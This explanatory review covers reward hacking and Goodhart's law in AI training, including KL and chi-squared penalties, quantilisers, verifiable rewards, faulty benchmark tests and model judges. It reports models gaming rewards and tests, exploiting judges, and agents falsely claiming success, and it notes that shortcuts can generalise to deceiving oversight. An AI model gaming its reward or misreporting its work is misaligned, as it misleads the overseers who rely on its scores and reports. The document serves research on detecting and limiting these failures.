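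Under a weak Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless; under a strong one, it does harm. Harm sets in when the proxy score U and the true value V become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs. This can happen when the error has a power-law tail, which shrinks like a power of x, such as 1/x². An output with low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot it by more, so the highest scores go to the worse outputs. But if V itself has a power-law tail, thicker than the error's, the correlation among the top-scoring outputs approaches 1, and optimising the proxy still helps.

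El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on selection when V is uniform and the error follows a power law. Under their rule, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select less than the top 14% of candidates, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule looks too strict, because it treats the standard deviation of V as 1, when a uniform value between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. With a correlation of 0.99 and an error tail proportional to 1/x^2.5, average V peaks when about the top 3% are selected, so even a correlation this high supports only modest selection.

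### A cheap way round the KL penalty

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows how heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty.

Take the 1/x² tail again. Errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million, and they average 2,000. If the model raises their probability to 1%, the average error rises by about 20, at a cost of

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

That is less than half the KL divergence of picking the better of two samples. Aiming for rarer errors requires even less. Errors above a million start with a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Theorem 1 states that with any heavy-tailed distribution, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

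If the error is instead light-tailed, for example normal with variance 4, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats can raise its average by at most 0.8. Theorem 2 generalises this to other light-tailed errors. Limiting the KL divergence limits the gain, and the maximum gain approaches zero as the KL limit does.

Theorem 3 extends this negative result to language models. A model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any reweighting of finished texts, some model produces it exactly. If V has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, some model with almost no KL divergence gets a very large reward while V barely changes.

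Theorem 4 is more reassuring, and it follows from the formula for the best model under a KL penalty of size c. That model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^(U/c) = e^(V/c) · e^(X/c).

When the true value V and the error X are independent, the second factor, which depends only on X, does not affect the distribution of V. The model therefore reaches the same V as it would if trained on the true objective with the same penalty. The error only adds to the KL divergence, and accounts for about four-fifths of it when V has variance 1 and X has variance 4. So if both tails are light and V has no upper limit, V grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

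An exploit that needs little KL divergence is only one of many ways to earn a high reward, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find it. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The model can then use that divergence to write better answers or to exploit errors in the reward. Once its exploits are rare and large, making them larger adds more reward than improving the answers would, so Kwa and colleagues expect V to end up close to its starting level.

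### Testing two reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed errors. The smaller was built on the language model Pythia and had 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger, Starling, had 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with some signs of a heavier tail. They also had a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 short texts, and Starling's scores for those looked roughly normal. They gave this second test more weight because a chatbot is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

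A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000. The researchers therefore searched for high-scoring text with a method others had developed for finding strings that get past a chatbot's safeguards. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats away from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

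This suggests, but does not prove, that the tails are light. The tests measured U, which could in principle be light-tailed even if V and X took large values that cancelled out, though the researchers thought this unlikely. A stronger search might also find heavy tails that theirs missed. They tested only two models, both small by 2026 standards, and did not rule out heavy tails in later sources of reward, because heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere.

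Developers can also ensure a light tail by capping the reward. This does little harm if large scores are mostly errors, and researchers routinely limit each reward in Atari games to between −1 and 1. It is a bad idea when V has a heavy tail. The paper's example is a trading agent, whose profits and losses can be huge. Under a cap, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

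### When bad outcomes attract the largest errors

If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed independent errors do no harm, then the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error, X, depends on the true value, V. Text that triggers a large error may do so through features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

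Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does when V and X are jointly normal. Among outputs with U above a high threshold m, the average V is approximately

m · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2·Cov(V, X)).

If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is zero, this gives one-fifth of m. With a covariance of −1 it gives zero, so optimisation achieves nothing, and at −1.5 each extra point of U lowers V by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome when both tails are light, but they assume that V varies more than X, which rules out the two cases with negative covariance.

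This simple dependence cannot explain a rise followed by a fall. When V and X are jointly normal, V changes with U at the same average rate everywhere, so if V falls as U rises among high scores, it also falls among ordinary ones. A developer would notice that the proxy ranked ordinary outputs backwards. The dangerous kind of dependence appears only among unusual outputs, where a developer checking ordinary ones would miss it.

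Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is zero on average at every level of V and never has a heavy tail. V is normal with variance 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. Under strong selection, average V approaches 1, because an output with V near 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score than one with V near 0. Average V is about 0.6 among outputs with U above 10 and 0.96 among those with U above 100. The paper states that average V returns to 0, which appears to be a slip. The example still shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors do not guarantee that average V keeps rising with selection, as it would if the errors were independent of V.

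Dependence can do much more damage when the error's tail varies with V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 outputs in 1,000 have V = 1 and normal errors with variance 1, while the other has V = −100 and errors with the 1/x² tail. About one in 350 outputs scoring above 5 is bad, but 99% of those scoring above 7 are. Someone who tested the proxy up to a score of 5 would have seen almost nothing wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own worst case made the error's tail grow thicker as V got worse. Optimisation drove V down without limit, even though the error had an average of zero and the same variance at every level of V.

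A thinner tail isn't always safer either. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, V is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly when V is small. Among outputs scoring above 100, average V falls to about 0.0001 with a 1/x² tail and to about 0.000001 with a 1/x³ tail. The thinner tail does worse here because it makes a large error a surer sign that V is tiny.

Some critics reject the equation U = V + X, which writes the proxy U as the true objective V plus an error X, because it suggests that the proxy contains the true objective with some noise added. They argue that on unfamiliar outputs, a proxy may have nothing to do with the true objective. The equation would still hold in that case, because X is defined as the difference between U and V.

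This objection undermines the assumption of independence, but the equation still holds. Let U and V be independent, each normal with variance 1. Then X = U − V has variance 2 and a covariance of −1 with V, and the formula for the jointly normal case correctly gives no gain. An independent error is plausible when the proxy contains an extra term unrelated to quality, such as a fondness for certain phrases. It is much less plausible when exploiting the error uses up resources that would otherwise go into V.

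To check for dependence, developers need people to judge V on high-scoring outputs, since ordinary ones may not show it. They can raise the optimisation pressure in stages and ask people to judge a sample at each stage. This works for summaries because people can usually recognise a bad one and it does no lasting harm.

### Does an unknown tail call for a limit on optimisation?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. It first observes that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the model cannot represent every function, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

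They add that nobody can determine the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true objective. An objective as broad as satisfying human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They therefore treat a strong Goodhart's law as a plausible default. Since the point at which optimisation becomes harmful is unknown, they want developers to stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or to restrict the model's size so that it cannot be optimised further.

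The inference from an unknown tail to a harmful one is weak. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions, and the little evidence from real reward models suggests light tails. Maier and colleagues also treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor, although dependence can matter as much. Even if people cannot derive beforehand the point at which more optimisation starts to make outputs worse, they can find it by judging outputs as optimisation proceeds.

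But that last reply holds only if going slightly past the turning point is survivable. If a system's mistakes might be irreversible, the argument for a safety margin is much stronger and doesn't depend on showing that harm is the default. A developer who cannot locate the turning point, however, cannot tell how large the margin should be. One way to set it is to measure how well the proxy works on familiar behaviour, then limit how far the system may depart from that behaviour.

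### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan took this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Let r be the correlation between U and V over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising U yields a policy with a lower V than the base policy.

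They measure the distance from the base policy with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If p is the distribution of behaviour before optimisation and q the distribution afterwards, then

χ²(q‖p) = the average, over behaviour y drawn from q, of q(y)/p(y) − 1.

Selecting the top tenth of outputs makes each of them ten times as likely, so the χ² divergence is 9. With all gains in standard deviations of the base policy's scores, the theorem is

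gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

This holds because the proxy U can be split into a part that varies linearly with V and a remainder that is uncorrelated with V under the base policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the distribution by a given χ² divergence can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of that divergence. Any gain in U beyond this limit for the remainder must come from V. The argument requires only that U and V have finite variance under the base policy, not independence or a light tail.

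The next table applies the theorem to a proxy with normally distributed scores and r = 0.9. The last column shows what happens if U and V are jointly normal.

| Outputs selected | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 25% | 1.27 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The theorem stops guaranteeing a gain somewhere between the top 10% and the top 1%. V may well keep rising after that, but the correlation on familiar behaviour is no longer enough to prove it. With r = 0.5, the theorem does not guarantee a gain even for the top half.

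A penalty based on the χ² divergence also makes the cheap exploit expensive. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% costs only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but the χ² divergence is 100. For errors above a million, the KL cost almost vanishes, while the χ² divergence is still 100. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much likelier an output has become, and the χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself. (The 1/x² tail has infinite variance, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but it does apply to heavy tails such as 1/x³.)

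*Correlated Proxies* recommends a penalty of √χ² times √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same formula.

The paper also argues for measuring the divergence in visit counts rather than in the choice of each action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked similar action by action, but over time it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ when a system holds a long conversation or uses tools.

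The researchers compared the penalties in five environments. In the tomato task, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The chatbot experiment used a large reward model as the true objective V and a small one as the proxy U. Higher scores are better throughout.

| True reward in | Base policy | Proxy optimised without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on V itself |
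|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising any of the proxies without a penalty did harm, but optimising them with the new χ² penalty on visit counts helped in every case. In the traffic and glucose tasks, training with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on V. In the pandemic task the figure was only 11%, presumably because good policies there look very different from the base policy. For the chatbot, the new penalty was only slightly better than the usual KL penalty.

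These figures show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers picked using the true reward. A developer would have to estimate r for the formula from human judgements of a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If those judgements are wrong in some consistent way, the estimate will be too high.

### Picking at random from the top tenth

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had proposed a simpler way to limit optimisation. Her quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser that considers only actions people might take.

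A quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If actions from that distribution cause an average harm k that the proxy ignores, the quantiliser causes at most k/q on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 10 times the trusted distribution's harm when choosing from the top 10%, and 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

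Suppose proxy scores for people's actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the actions do hidden harm worth 0.05 points on average. Choosing at random from the top 10% raises the average score to 1.75 and the average harm to at most 0.5, for a net value of at least 1.25. Choosing from the top 1% raises the score to 2.67 but could raise the harm to 5. A maximiser has no such bound, since it might always choose the one action that crashes the stock market. Best-of-n sampling does have a similar bound, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as in a single sample.

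Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case. The result depends on the proxy not greatly underrating actions, though it may overrate them by any amount. Suppose 1% of people's actions bring a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% do hidden harm of 1,000, so that the hidden effects average zero. A quantiliser choosing from the top 1% might pick only the harmful actions.

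When hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation of people has a guarantee. When hidden losses are limited, either outright optimisation of the proxy or pure imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* suggests that a fully autonomous system doing open-ended work faces unlimited effects in both directions. The post leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's assumption.

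Carey tested quantilisers on three games with faulty proxies, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimiser in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned to imitate the top-ranked fraction q of the demonstrations, so a small q left them few examples to learn from, and their behaviour only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

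Long tasks are a problem for quantilisers even in theory. If an accident requires ten unusual actions in a row, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth at every step can make the accident up to ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans limits the factor to ten, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. MIRI said that quantilisation is no "magic bullet" and depends heavily on the choice of distribution. It also works badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

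### Written and learned proxies compared

Learned reward models have an advantage wherever the guarantee depends on familiar behaviour. Developers usually train them on outputs from the base policy, so if a model generalises well to similar outputs, its scores will correlate with human judgements of them. Someone writing an objective by hand has to imagine the relevant behaviour instead. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as drivers behave like people, who almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road.

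Hand-written objectives have the advantage when the guarantee depends on the form of the score, because the people who write them can inspect and cap them. They may also come closer to Taylor's assumption, because people who write down a goal tend to forget harms more than benefits, while a reward model can err in either direction. That tendency is a judgement, and nobody has measured it.

| Condition | What it guarantees | How to check it | Which kind of proxy is likelier to meet it |
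|---|---|---|---|
| The error has a tail thinner than any exponential and is independent of V | V keeps rising with U, if V has no upper limit | Sample scores and search for extreme ones; have people judge high-scoring outputs | Learned for the thin tail, on evidence from two models; neither for independence |
| V has a thicker power-law tail than the error, and the two are independent | The highest scores remain informative about V | Collect data on extreme values of V | Depends on the task |
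| The reward has a cap | No cheap exploit of a KL penalty through huge errors, though V need not rise | Read the definition of the reward | Written, though developers can also cap a learned score |
| U and V correlate under the base policy, and the χ² divergence is small enough for that correlation | V is no lower than under the base policy | Have people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour; estimate the divergence | Learned |
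| The proxy rarely underrates an action, and the system picks at random from the top fraction q of trusted actions | Hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted actions | Estimate the harm that trusted actions do; look for benefits the proxy leaves out | Written, probably |

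## Written checks, rubrics and constitutions in training (2022-2026)

Learned reward models beat hand-written formulas at judging summaries, but for mathematics and programming many developers have gone back to written objectives. They use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by an explicit check, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or running unit tests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, attributes the recent popularity of these rewards to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

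### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek had used both kinds of reward for an earlier model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its researchers applied rules wherever they could, because they considered rules "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and used a learned reward model for everything else. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they describe training a first version of the new model, R1-Zero, on rules alone:

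reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, the developers ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The format term rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated markers.

The researchers left out neural reward models because they had observed language models hacking them during large-scale reinforcement learning. They also said that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

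R1-Zero was trained under heavy optimisation pressure. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million answers. The KL penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point, because the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a test, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

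DeepSeek's researchers were much more cautious with learned rewards. The last stage of training for the full R1 model had 1,700 steps, and they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because they had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

This is one developer's account of its own training, and rising scores don't prove that the rule supplied the useful information. *Sailing by the Stars* mentions a finding that random or even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

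The rules also did nothing to discourage R1-Zero's reasoning from being hard to read and sometimes switching between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added a written reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also brought back learned rewards for general requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | Final R1 |
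|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces percentile (programming) | 80.4 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last stage, which included the learned rewards, helped most with general requests. However, AI models judge the answers in the last two benchmarks. The researchers also built the training data for their helpfulness reward by asking DeepSeek-V3 to compare answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what AI judges like rather than what users want.

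### Why an exact check is harder to exploit

If the true objective V is a correct final answer and the answer key has no mistakes, a comparison with the key has no error for an optimiser to exploit. This check is pass-or-fail, so honest solutions can reach the maximum score. A learned reward model gives almost every output a slightly different score, so a stronger search can always look for a higher one.

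Even an imperfect check can be fairly robust. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability p, every correct answer passes, and a wrong answer passes with probability ε. Then

share of passing answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p)·ε).

With p = 20% and ε = 1% (both invented), 96% of passing answers are correct. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the 96% stays the same, because all passing answers have the same score and best-of-n can only pick among them at random. The same is true of the best model under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor.

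This protection weakens on hard problems. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% of the answers that pass the same check are correct. Developers therefore need stricter checks when they move on to tasks their models can barely do.

Real training can also raise ε. The calculation treats each problem separately, but reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour across many problems at once. A trick that gets wrong code past the tests for one problem may work on thousands of others, and training will reinforce it each time it works.

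### Tests that reject correct code

Written checks can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers used for years to measure coding ability. A model is credited with solving a problem if its fix passes that problem's unit tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark.

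OpenAI audited the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These made up about 16% of the full set, so if no solution could pass their tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and faulty tests, rather than the models' ability, may have been limiting further gains. The 59.4% does not apply to the problems that models usually solved, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were likely to have faulty tests.

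The audit also found contamination: benchmark problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorised the original fix may pass a flawed test that a different but correct fix would fail. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

In terms of U = V + X, these tests have a negative error X on good solutions. Developers used this benchmark for measurement, but similar tests would do more harm as a training reward, because training on them would teach the model to avoid correct solutions and guess details the problem never mentioned. People had already screened these 500 problems for fairness, so larger and less carefully checked training sets presumably contain such tests too.

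Checks that look only at the outcome also give a valid argument and a made-up one the same reward if they end in the same answer, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their survey cites evidence that shortcuts learned in training can generalise to deception and to gaming of human oversight. If so, a badly written coding test could cause harm beyond bad code. Wang and colleagues claim only that this generalisation can happen, and don't show that it usually does.

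### Rewarding a model for sounding like a lawyer

A written reward can fail completely when it measures only the appearance of good work. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3), with no weight on correctness.

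After training, the model's answers were 81% longer and had about 11 times as many citations and legal terms. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of answers in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

The training records suggest that the model ran out of space before it reached the final line, where it was meant to write "Yes" or "No". The researchers had limited answers to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, so the model filled the space available. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this was the cause or the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer, and that a longer limit would help to distinguish the two. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but on only about 35 questions. On a smaller test set it was right once in five.

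The researchers had capped each feature at three standard deviations from its usual value, so the failure didn't come from enormous scores. A cap prevents the easy exploits that heavy-tailed errors allow, but it doesn't fix a reward that leaves out the point of the task. They also checked whether citations looked structurally plausible. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers to held-out questions passed, but only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist.

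The researchers designed this reward to fail, and nobody would deploy it, but it shows that a written proxy can fail as badly as any learned one. An answer key is robust because it tests what people want, rather than because it is written down.

### Running a program or guessing whether it works

Few experiments compare an exact check with a learned verifier on the same task. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, made this comparison using very small programs. Each hidden target program was four instructions long, in a language with six simple instructions, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate program's true score was the fraction of eight inputs on which it gave the right output.

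The exact check ran each candidate program. The learned verifier was a linear regression that predicted a program's score from its length and from how often each instruction and each pair of neighbouring instructions appeared. For each of the 60 tasks, the researchers trained it on 1,000 random programs with known scores. They then used best-of-n sampling with each verifier.

A single random program scored 0.079 on average. Choosing among 2,048 programs by running them raised the score to 0.831. When the learned verifier chose, the score rose until about 512 programs, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the verifier's predictions kept rising.

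The exact check could not have lost this comparison, because it computed the score the researchers used to measure success. The experiment therefore measures how a weak learned verifier fails and provides no evidence about flaws in real unit tests. A regression that counts instructions is also far cruder than a modern reward model.

The researchers then ran a larger version, with about 10 billion possible programs, and stated in advance what results would count against their claims. The simple verifier levelled off instead of collapsing, scoring 0.191 at 256 draws and 0.184 at 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. A stronger verifier, built from decision trees and 359 features, improved throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357, but its final score was only 59% of that achieved by running the programs. The sharp fall in the small experiment therefore does not happen in every case, although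 both learned verifiers wasted much of the extra search.

A simple model estimates how many extra samples are needed when programs are chosen by predicted rather than true scores. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, choosing the best of n samples by predicted score achieves r times the gain of choosing by true score. With r = 0.5, it takes about 31 samples to match the best of 4 chosen by an exact check. The model did not accurately predict the results for other kinds of data, so its figures are only a rough guide.

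### Using an exact check to correct a learned one

Reddy M and Karmakar also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. They compared four rewards. The first came from a simple learned model that they left unchanged. The second and third came from the same model, updated every 25 steps with new labels for 10% of the latest programs. An AI judge supplied the labels for one, and running the unit tests supplied them for the other. The fourth reward came directly from the unit tests.

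| Reward | Final reward in training | Final score on the unit tests | Best score on the unit tests during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Learned model, updated with an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Learned model, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Unit tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

When the reward model was left unchanged, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation appeared, and the language model ended up writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long. Updating the reward model prevented most of the damage. This provides some of the evidence missing from the work of Gao and colleagues, who calculated the benefits of retraining but did not test them. The judge's labels corrected the reward model less well than the test results did, because they differed from those results by an average of 0.32 on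 a scale from 0 to 1.

Each row comes from a single training run, and the runs are noisy. Even the run rewarded by the tests themselves finished a third below its best score, so not all of the decline in the other rows is due to a bad proxy. The collapse of the unchanged model is much too large to be noise, but the gap between the two updated models might shrink or disappear in repeat runs.

### Larger models and more informative rewards

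Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied written rewards for models that process both images and text. In their main task, a model sees an image and a question, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, then judged which responses showed reward hacking.

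| Size of the trained model (parameters) | Hacking with the form-only reward | Hacking with the keyword reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, as did models trained with the more informative keyword reward, but neither change eliminated hacking. With the form-only reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than the model's responses before reinforcement learning. The keyword reward cut this to 26.4% and raised average quality at every model size.

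The decline with model size contrasts with the simulations of Pan and colleagues. Perhaps the larger image models were good enough at the real task to earn the reward by doing it, though neither study tested this explanation.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning had created the failures or merely left old ones in place. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen during training than among all responses. This suggests that training was reinforcing the bad behaviour.

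A more elaborate reward did not always reduce hacking. When the researchers added keywords to check whether a response described the image correctly, hacking in the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. A response could earn the keyword points by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. When an AI judge checked the evidence instead, hacking fell relative to the simpler reward. But they tested the judge on questions about charts rather than on the safety task, so the comparison between keywords and judges is loose. All these hacking rates depend on an AI judge, which the researchers accept is an imperfect stand-in for people.

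### When people write the text and a model interprets it

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that recognises good work, but people can describe what they want in ordinary language. They can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task, and use a language model, called a model judge, to score outputs against it. This combines a written objective with a learned one, because people choose the criteria and a language model determines whether an output meets them.

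Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, applied the same idea to general behaviour. People wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. A language model used these to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers trained it on the revised answers. The model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and developers trained a reward model on its choices instead of human judgements about harm. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is much longer and gives reasons for much of its guidance.

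A constitution can be short because the model applying it has already learned what words such as "harm" mean. Training then optimises for the model's interpretation of the principles, which may differ from what the writers meant. Explaining the reasons for the principles should help with cases the writers did not foresee, but it also leaves more to interpretation.

For questions with a known answer that could be expressed in many ways, DeepSeek used a learned model to decide whether a response matched the answer. It also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

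| Kind of reward | What people write | What a model contributes | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or unit tests | The whole check | Nothing | Bad work that passes and good work that fails |
| Known answer with a model judge | The correct answer | Whether the response matches it | Mistaken matches |
| Rubric with a model judge | The criteria | Whether the output meets them | Missing criteria and convincing failures |
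| Constitution | General principles | Comparisons between outputs, and a reward model fitted to them | Gaps in the text, the judge's blind spots and the fit |
| Learned from human choices | Instructions to labelers | The whole scoring rule | Labelers' mistakes and the fit |

Errors can accumulate when models are trained on AI judgements. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of another model's approximation of human values. If the judge prefers confident answers, a reward model trained on its choices will learn that preference, and the model trained against that reward will exploit it.

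### How well model judges hold up

Reddy M and Karmakar tested two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Python programs that Haiku had written. The judges scored the code without running it, and unit tests provided the true score. When Haiku picked between two programs, its choices achieved 84% of the highest score available. With 32 programs to choose from, this fell to 73%. Sonnet's figure fell only from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

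They then tried to fool the weaker judge by asking a model to write subtly wrong code, but this failed because most of the code was correct. Ordinary code fooled the judge more effectively. Among 32 honest attempts at each problem, the judge's score for the most overrated one exceeded its test score by 0.53 on average. Selection among honest outputs will therefore pick out the ones a judge misjudges, even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. However, the problems were easy, and selecting from at most 32 attempts applies far less pressure than reinforcement learning does.

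Changing a judge's instructions does not always correct it, which limits an apparent advantage of using one. When the researchers showed the weaker judge a record of its past mistakes, its average error on the programs it selected rose from 0.35 to 0.40. Using test results to train a small separate model that adjusted the judge's scores cut the error to 0.15. Clearer instructions may well help in other cases, but developers have to measure whether they do.

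Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had more success with written changes in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They used customer-service tasks, where an agent might politely say it has made a booking when the booking has failed. The final state of a database shows what happened. An algorithm repeatedly rewrote the judge's rubric and kept the versions whose verdicts best matched these outcomes.

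The judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the new one. This is a reduction of about a third, and amounts to only three attempts, though the paper describes it as roughly half. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The judge had only 7 billion parameters, and nobody trained an agent against either rubric, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would survive optimisation. People can, however, read the new rubric and see which criterion led to a verdict.

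### Matching the proxy to the task

For a mathematics problem with a single answer, or a small program with thorough tests, the evidence favours a written check. It takes little compute to run and can withstand millions of attempts, provided models can solve a reasonable share of the problems honestly. People still need to inspect a sample of the passing answers, because a model can reach a high pass rate either by learning the skill or by exploiting a hole in the tests.

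Learned rewards suit writing, summaries and advice better than formulas that count words or citations, but developers have to optimise less against them. Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward signal, it relied on examples from human annotators and kept reinforcement learning short.

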